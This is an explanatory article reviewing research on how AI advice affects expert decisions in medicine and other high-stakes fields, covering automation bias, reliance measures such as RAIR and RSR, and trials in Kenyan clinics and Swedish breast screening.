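# AI advice in high-stakes expert decisions: how wrong advice causes harm and what prevents it

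## What is AI advice to an expert, and when are the stakes high?

AI advice is any output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that an expert sees before making a decision. The expert may be a doctor choosing a treatment, a lawyer preparing a court filing or an intelligence analyst proposing a military target. Software that advises an expert but leaves the decision to them is called a decision support system. This arrangement is based on the assumption that the expert will use good advice and reject bad advice. Since the 1990s, when they studied pilots and other operators of automated machinery, researchers have doubted that experts will reject bad advice.

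### The forms of advice

In breast cancer screening, software can serve as a second reader that analyses the same X-ray as the radiologist and gives a separate verdict on whether the patient needs further tests. A prescribing system issues an alert when a doctor orders a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes. A risk score estimates how likely a future event is, such as a defendant reoffending. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) mentions judges who use such tools in bail decisions.

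Other advice comes as text. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to write in ordinary language, can draft a patient's discharge instructions for the doctor to correct and sign, or answer a question directly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a research system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it drew on. In war, the advice may be a ranked list of people or buildings that an analyst reviews as possible targets.

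Some of these forms are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can compare a second reader's verdict with the image. A draft is harder to check because it may contain dozens of statements, and the dangerous flaw may be something it leaves out. A missing alert can also mislead, since a doctor who has come to depend on alerts may assume that no alert means no problem. A risk score of 30% cannot be proved right or wrong by one defendant's outcome, so the scores can be checked only against the outcomes of many defendants.

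Doctors now use such tools routinely, at least in the United States. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about their own practice, 72% said they used at least one of 17 listed AI applications. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, puts the share who use AI at 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered. The 2023 figure was 38%, so use has nearly doubled even on the stricter count, although the list of applications has grown since then and all the answers are self-reported.

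Most of this use is for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to summarise patients' charts, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Errors in the other tasks can also harm patients. For example, a doctor who reads a summary in place of the chart will not see an allergy that the summary omits.

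### What makes the stakes high

Whether advice is high-stakes depends on the decision it informs. The same LLM can draft a parking reminder and a plan for stopping a blood thinner before surgery. Four properties of the decision matter.

The first is severity. A wrong decision can end a life or a career, take away a person's liberty, or lose a legal case. The other three determine how much chance anyone has to repair the mistake. The second is whether the harm can be reversed. A surgeon cannot put back a healthy organ, but an appeal court can overturn a bad ruling, though the appeal takes time and money. The third is how long the expert has to decide, because checking takes time. An emergency doctor may have seconds where a lawyer has a week. The fourth is whether the person harmed can contest the decision. A defendant who loses a bail hearing knows about the decision and can challenge it.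 An unconscious patient cannot, and neither can a person on a target list who doesn't know the list exists.

European law uses much the same tests, apart from time. The AI Act's *Article 7* sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the law's list of high-risk systems. The criteria include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can realistically opt out, how much less power they have than the organisation using the system, and what redress the law already gives them. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome could be reversed, and it cannot count any outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

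The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some medical software. In guidance it revised in January 2026, the agency treats urgency as a sign of higher risk. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it reasons that clinicians are more prone to automation bias when they have too little time to consider other information. The FDA also considers how far the software automates the task, according to a commentary in the National Law Review.

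### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Aviation researchers distinguished early on between errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real fault because no warning sounded.

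In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called excessive reliance "misuse" and said it led to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They explained the problem largely by how people with several tasks shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

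That last conclusion is strong, and it is based on older automation. The more recent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, finds signs of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias's size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. The report's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is very different from reading scans, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often specialists would show this bias.

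Over-reliance means following wrong advice in a particular case, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Some researchers use the words more loosely, for accepting too much or too little advice overall, but the case-by-case meaning is more useful for working out who got hurt and why. Both terms describe what a person does, not their state of mind. A doctor can distrust a system and still follow it because it seems the best option available. A careful doctor who weighs all the evidence can still be persuaded by a wrong answer, which is over-reliance without any automation bias.

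### How researchers measure reliance

A simple way to measure reliance is to count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this counts experts as relying on the AI even when they would have given the right answer anyway. They instead have the expert decide alone, see the AI's answer, and then decide again.

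The expert's first answer, the AI's answer and the expert's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the expert and the AI agreed from the start, because when an expert keeps a shared answer, nobody can tell whose judgment the expert relied on. They base two measures on the other four.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the expert was first wrong and the AI right:

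RAIR = cases in which the expert switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the expert was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

RSR = cases in which the expert kept the right answer ⁠÷ all cases in which the expert was first right and the AI wrong

Every case that lowers RAIR is one of under-reliance, and every case that lowers RSR is one of over-reliance. An expert who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the opposite scores. An expert who tosses a coin to decide whether to switch will average 50% on both. The two scores add up to 100% in all three cases, so only a higher total is a sign that the expert can tell good advice from bad.

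The measures require a person to answer before seeing the advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues object that in real work the advice often arrives with the case. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being measured, since people tend to anchor on what they have already said. The method works much better for questions with one right answer than for a ten-page draft. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, lists the RAIR and RSR approach as one of three main ones and finds little research on whether any of them works across different fields. Still, RAIR and RSR separate two behaviours that a single accuracy figure combines.

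### From reliance to accuracy

With the two measures in hand, the accuracy of an expert with AI follows from simple arithmetic:

Final accuracy = share both right + (share only AI right × RAIR) + (share only expert right × RSR)

The formula assumes that experts keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. This is close to true in at least one experiment. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians make 736 decisions about skin-disease questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer. The formula gives a final accuracy of 83.4% from their counts, and the measured accuracy was 82.6%. The difference comes from six decisions in which a physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given.

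In an invented example, an expert and an AI system each judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right in 74% of them, only the AI in 16%, only the expert in 6%, and neither in 4%. The expert is therefore right in 80% of cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the AI is right in 90%. The expert then sees the AI's answers, with RAIR and RSR both at 65%.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right after the advice | Wrong after the advice |
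|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 740 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 104 | 56 |
| Only the expert right | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| Neither right | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 883 | 117 |

The expert with AI scored 88.3%, well above the expert alone and a little below the AI alone. The score was lower than the AI's because the expert rejected 56 of its right answers and corrected only 39 of its wrong ones.

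### How a better average can hide harm

That result may be a success, since the advice removed 104 of the expert's errors. But the advice also introduced 21 new errors in cases the expert had got right without help, and an accuracy score weights all errors equally.

Suppose each of the 104 corrected errors would have left a patient using the wrong cream on a rash for a week, while each of the 21 new errors is a skin cancer that the doctor recognised but then dismissed because the AI classified it as harmless. If a new error does five times as much damage as a corrected one, which is a modest ratio for a missed cancer against a rash, the advice prevents 104 units of harm and causes 105. Patients are then slightly worse off overall, even though accuracy has risen by more than eight points.

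Accuracy also doesn't show how the expert used the advice. If the expert in the same 1,000 cases were more deferential, with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 25%, final accuracy would still be 88.3%, but the advice would correct 128 errors and introduce 45. The new errors would then need to be only about three times as severe as the corrected ones for the harm to outweigh the benefit. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly point out that when the AI is right more often than not, an attempt to improve how people use it can raise accuracy just by making them agree with it more often, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

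The severities in this example are invented, and the new errors could just as well be the milder ones, in which case the average would understate the benefit. To find out, a study would have to record which errors the advice removed, which it introduced and how each would have affected the patient. Chanda and colleagues consider the switch from a right answer to a wrong one the more dangerous class of error, and warn that it can become more common while average accuracy improves. Schemmer and colleagues also raise a moral difference between an expert who lacked the knowledge to decide correctly and one who abandoned a correct decision because of the AI's advice. The 21 patients harmed in the first version of the example are not among the 104 who benefited, and each would have received the right decision if the doctor had never seen the advice.

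## Do experts decide better with AI advice?

In experiments, people with AI advice usually decide better than people without it, but often worse than the AI alone. Reviewers have judged that clinicians using an AI tool in real clinics wrote better notes and made fewer errors. There is much less evidence that these tools improve patients' health. Two large randomised trials, one in Kenyan primary care and one in Swedish breast screening, showed no statistically significant improvement in their main outcomes, though the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with far less work. Both trials were medical, and lawyers or intelligence analysts may respond to AI advice differently.

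### Experiments on set tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well people performed with AI. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or paid online workers.

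The researchers put these different tests on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Making a diagnosis is a decision task, while writing a discharge letter is closer to a creation task.

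It also mattered who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrate both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
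| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One reason for the losses is that an expert with AI beats the AI alone only if the AI errors they catch outnumber the right answers they reject. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, RAIR and RSR would both have to rise from 65% to about 73% for the expert just to match the AI.

The same condition applies in reverse when the expert is better at the task than the AI, so arithmetic alone does not explain why those combinations gained. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. If they are right, combinations with stronger AI systems will more often beat the expert but do worse than the AI alone.

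Explaining the AI's answer and showing its confidence level are both popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court.

### Doctors with language models

Most of those experiments predate doctors' use of LLMs. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an early and much-quoted study, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

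Physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Nobody knows exactly why. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4 in advance, while the physicians typed whatever they thought of, so poor prompting may be part of the reason. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations, and that its confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and the 92% is less impressive than it looks because human clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis.

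Physicians have gained more on other tasks. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy differed considerably between formats of advice, but neither an LLM's standard answer nor its list of possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy over no advice.

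Pooling the studies has not settled whether clinicians decide better with an LLM. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two could be combined on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with either a large harm or a large benefit. Scores that combined diagnosis and management rose by about 5 points on average, but the expected range in a new setting was from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

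In that review's most worrying result, clinicians with an LLM wrote higher-quality documentation, but factual error rates were about 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues considered these rates high enough to undermine the gain. A well-organised note can still contain a wrong dose, and its polish may make the mistake harder to notice.

Reviews covering a wider range of medical AI found results similar to Vaccaro's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely get the full benefit of combining their strengths. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and also found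 that junior clinicians tended to gain more, though not in every study.

Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgment first. Experiments that measure RAIR and RSR require that initial judgment, so they may understate how much the same advice would help in ordinary use.

Most published studies report a benefit from AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found this especially in diagnostic interpretation, but the studies usually measured short-term task performance, not patient outcomes.

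### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma, treat most of its patients. They have few senior colleagues to consult, so advice from an LLM could plausibly help them more than it would help a specialist in a teaching hospital.

The company's tool, AI Consult, was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It automatically analyses the patient's record as the officer fills it in, and shows green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. The officer can accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

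*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool in 16 clinics. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Physicians, also unaware of the group, then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

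Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which means the LLM cut the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure) by an estimated 23%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Because that range includes 1, which means no difference in odds, the trial did not establish any effect.

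### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw rates are slightly worse with the LLM, but the adjusted ratio is better. Both can be correct, because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the LLM and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585.

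If treatment fails more often at some clinics, whichever group has more patients there will look worse, whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

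The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis gives more weight to comparisons within each clinic, where patients are more alike.

This explanation for the Kenyan figures is likely but unproven. It fits the separate estimates for each clinic, which favoured the LLM in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each estimate was very uncertain. Differences between officers could also have contributed, since a few officers with many failures affect the raw total more than the adjusted result.

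The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but it is still imprecise. It is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Given the results, an effect that large is unlikely, but there may be a smaller one.

In the LLM group, 14 patients went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the other group. Reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could easily have missed a rare but serious harm.

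### Better notes and ignored alerts

The officers' records did improve. A panel of family physicians rated 2,000 consultations, and the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note each had about 70% higher odds of a better rating with the LLM.

Some of the improvement in these ratings may reflect the LLM's writing rather than a change in what officers thought or did, because the software let them copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into the record. More specific measures of care changed little. Officers with the LLM were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost to run.

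The panel also audited 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The physicians then considered whether each officer had been justified in following or not following the advice, and said no in 716 cases (71.6%). At least 289 of these decisions were made by officers who had taken only part of the advice, because that many would remain even if everyone who ignored an alert or fully followed one had been wrong to do so. Presumably many of these officers acted on the easy part and left out something important.

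The most common problem in these cases was probably under-reliance on the tool, although research on automation bias would suggest over-reliance. An officer who followed the wrong one of the 42 bad alerts could still have hurt someone. The audit covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often the tool failed to flag a real error.

### The earlier Penda study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of almost the same tool, reported more encouraging results. It compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics and reported that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. The later trial had Gates Foundation funding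 and an independent panel, but two of its authors held Penda stock options, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help.

The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which is a strength. But when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged the written record, so there is the same risk that the LLM improved the note more than the care.

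The improvement at Penda took considerable effort. In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's alerts left serious ones unresolved almost as often as colleagues who never saw them, and diagnostic errors fell so little that it could have been chance. Managers then coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. By the end, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert had fallen to 20%, against 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran without displaying its output. The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

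An infant who arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet display reliably. Korom and colleagues reported that following the guidance would likely have averted or reduced the harm. In the group whose clinicians had no access to the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after it generated similar alerts that no clinician could see.

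Despite their conflicting headlines, both Penda studies found that reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, and that patients did not do significantly better. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said on a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians didn't. That difference could be chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

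### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast cancer screening is a more direct test, because a radiologist's decision determines whether a cancer is found. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary.

In the screening that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the image first and turn the marks on at the end. They could see the risk score throughout.

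Nearly 106,000 women took part. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) under standard double reading. They made 44.2% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was practically the same. The main outcome, which took longer to collect, was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

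Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are also compatible with a higher rate. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the upper end of that interval was below 1.20, and the result met this criterion.

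The trial counted 82 missed cancers with AI support and 93 without it, but it does not show that AI caused the difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), calls the reduction non-significant but supports a role for AI in screening.

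Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Unless the drop was this small only by chance, most of the extra cancers would not have appeared in that time. Some would have been found later, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have harmed the patient. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the mildest kind of non-invasive cancer. It will take longer to learn whether finding these extra cancers saves lives.

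MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI to replace many second readings without losing safety. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI advice, because the AI also determined how many radiologists looked at each image, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. Most of its 16 radiologists were also very experienced, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines.

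### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

In primary care, many patients get better whatever the clinician decides, so even meaningfully better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. For example, a patient with a mild viral infection usually recovers even if the clinician misdiagnoses it.

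Other patients do badly for reasons advice can't fix, such as being unable to afford a test or not taking their medicine. Advice can also prevent a failure only if the clinician acts on it. Suppose treatment fails for 2% of patients, correct advice could prevent a quarter of those failures, and clinicians act on it in one in five of those cases. The failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. A trial would need roughly 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even before allowing for similarities between patients who share a clinician. Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

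The phone calls after 14 days were also too early to detect some benefits. Treating high blood pressure properly today, for example, may prevent a stroke in ten years. Penda also had less room to improve than many clinics, because it already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback.

Even if average results improve or stay the same, AI advice may have caused new errors that offset some or all of the ones it corrected. Neither Penda study shows that this happened, but comparing failure rates could not rule it out.

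Finally, a wrong decision can score better than a right one on some outcome measures. In the earlier Penda study, 7.9% of patients whose prescriptions reviewers considered inappropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Patients who wanted an antibiotic and got one may have left satisfied, so a clinician who followed good advice and refused could look worse on this measure.

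## What do experts do when the advice is wrong?

Experts often follow wrong advice. In studies that also recorded their unaided decisions, they usually did worse with the wrong advice than on their own. In one recent trial, doctors were less accurate when a chatbot's suggestions contained errors, even though they had received 20 hours of training in AI. Explaining the AI's answer has rarely helped. But staff at a US child-welfare hotline overrode many wrong risk scores, probably because they could still see the records behind the scores.

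### Errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional references. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor could identify.

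Nobody had to use the advice. About 70% of the participants in both groups did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They also scored the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, scores were 14.0 percentage points lower with flawed advice (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and 18.3 points lower on the first-choice diagnosis alone.

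These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Some physicians never opened the flawed advice, so the loss was probably larger among those who read it.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares physicians given wrong advice with physicians given right advice. Some of the difference between the groups therefore reflects the benefit of right advice rather than harm from wrong advice. For example, a physician who would have missed the diagnosis anyway was not made less accurate by copying a different wrong answer from ChatGPT.

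Experts and AI systems can also make the same mistake independently, so a match with wrong advice does not prove over-reliance. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of cases when they saw its suggestion and in 40.4% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

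### Real errors with citations attached

Chanda and colleagues avoided both problems. They recorded each physician's answer before showing CORA's, and the wrong answers were ones CORA had actually produced. The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. The invitation to the physicians did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

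On each of 16 multiple-choice questions, physicians rated whether each passage CORA cited contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, so physicians gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases in which CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. Their counts also show how accuracy changed when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

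| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| Total | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about as much as right advice raised it. Average accuracy improved because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

The citations strongly predicted which way physicians went:

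| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians adopted the advice 77% of the time when it was right and abandoned a right answer 65% of the time when it was wrong. When no citation seemed supportive, they kept nearly all their right answers but also rejected two-thirds of CORA's right answers. The 92% therefore reflects a general reluctance to switch as well as good judgment.

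Relying on the citations was reasonable. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the middle column, so a physician who always deferred to it there would have gained far more than they lost. The problem was the other 23, where a physician who knew the answer read a passage that seemed to prove them wrong. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

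The evidence that citations caused the switching is weaker than the percentages suggest. Chanda and colleagues had the physicians rate citation support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, rather than randomising it, so some physicians may have been persuaded first and then read the citations generously. The RSR figures are also based on only 48 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. A firmer test would randomly attach supporting citations, irrelevant citations or no citations to both right and wrong answers.

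### Do explanations help experts catch errors?

Developers had hoped that experts would spot a bad recommendation if they could see the reasons for it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail.

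Each clinician saw two written cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced each prediction. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

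Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The change from that baseline depended on which predictions they saw:

| Predictions | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from biased predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the model's prediction, but the clinician still has to work out why. To reject the pneumonia prediction, a clinician would have to realise that the model had treated thin bones as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia.

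Jabbour and colleagues also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, so their trial shows that biased advice was worse than none. When predictions came without heatmaps, a biased one lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. At those rates, clinicians would be more accurate without the AI if more than about one in five predictions were biased.

An LLM can give its reasons in words, which might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation. The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors.

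Their figures on wrong diagnoses do not clearly support that. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw its reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% when they saw the standard answer. Most of the benefit must have come from cases where GPT-4 was right. The step-by-step version was also slightly more accurate than the standard one (80% against 75%), and the advantage for radiologists remained after one adjustment for such differences but not after another.

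A third format listed five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering what it leaves out. But the list's first diagnosis was wrong more often than the answers in the other formats, so the comparison does not cover exactly the same cases.

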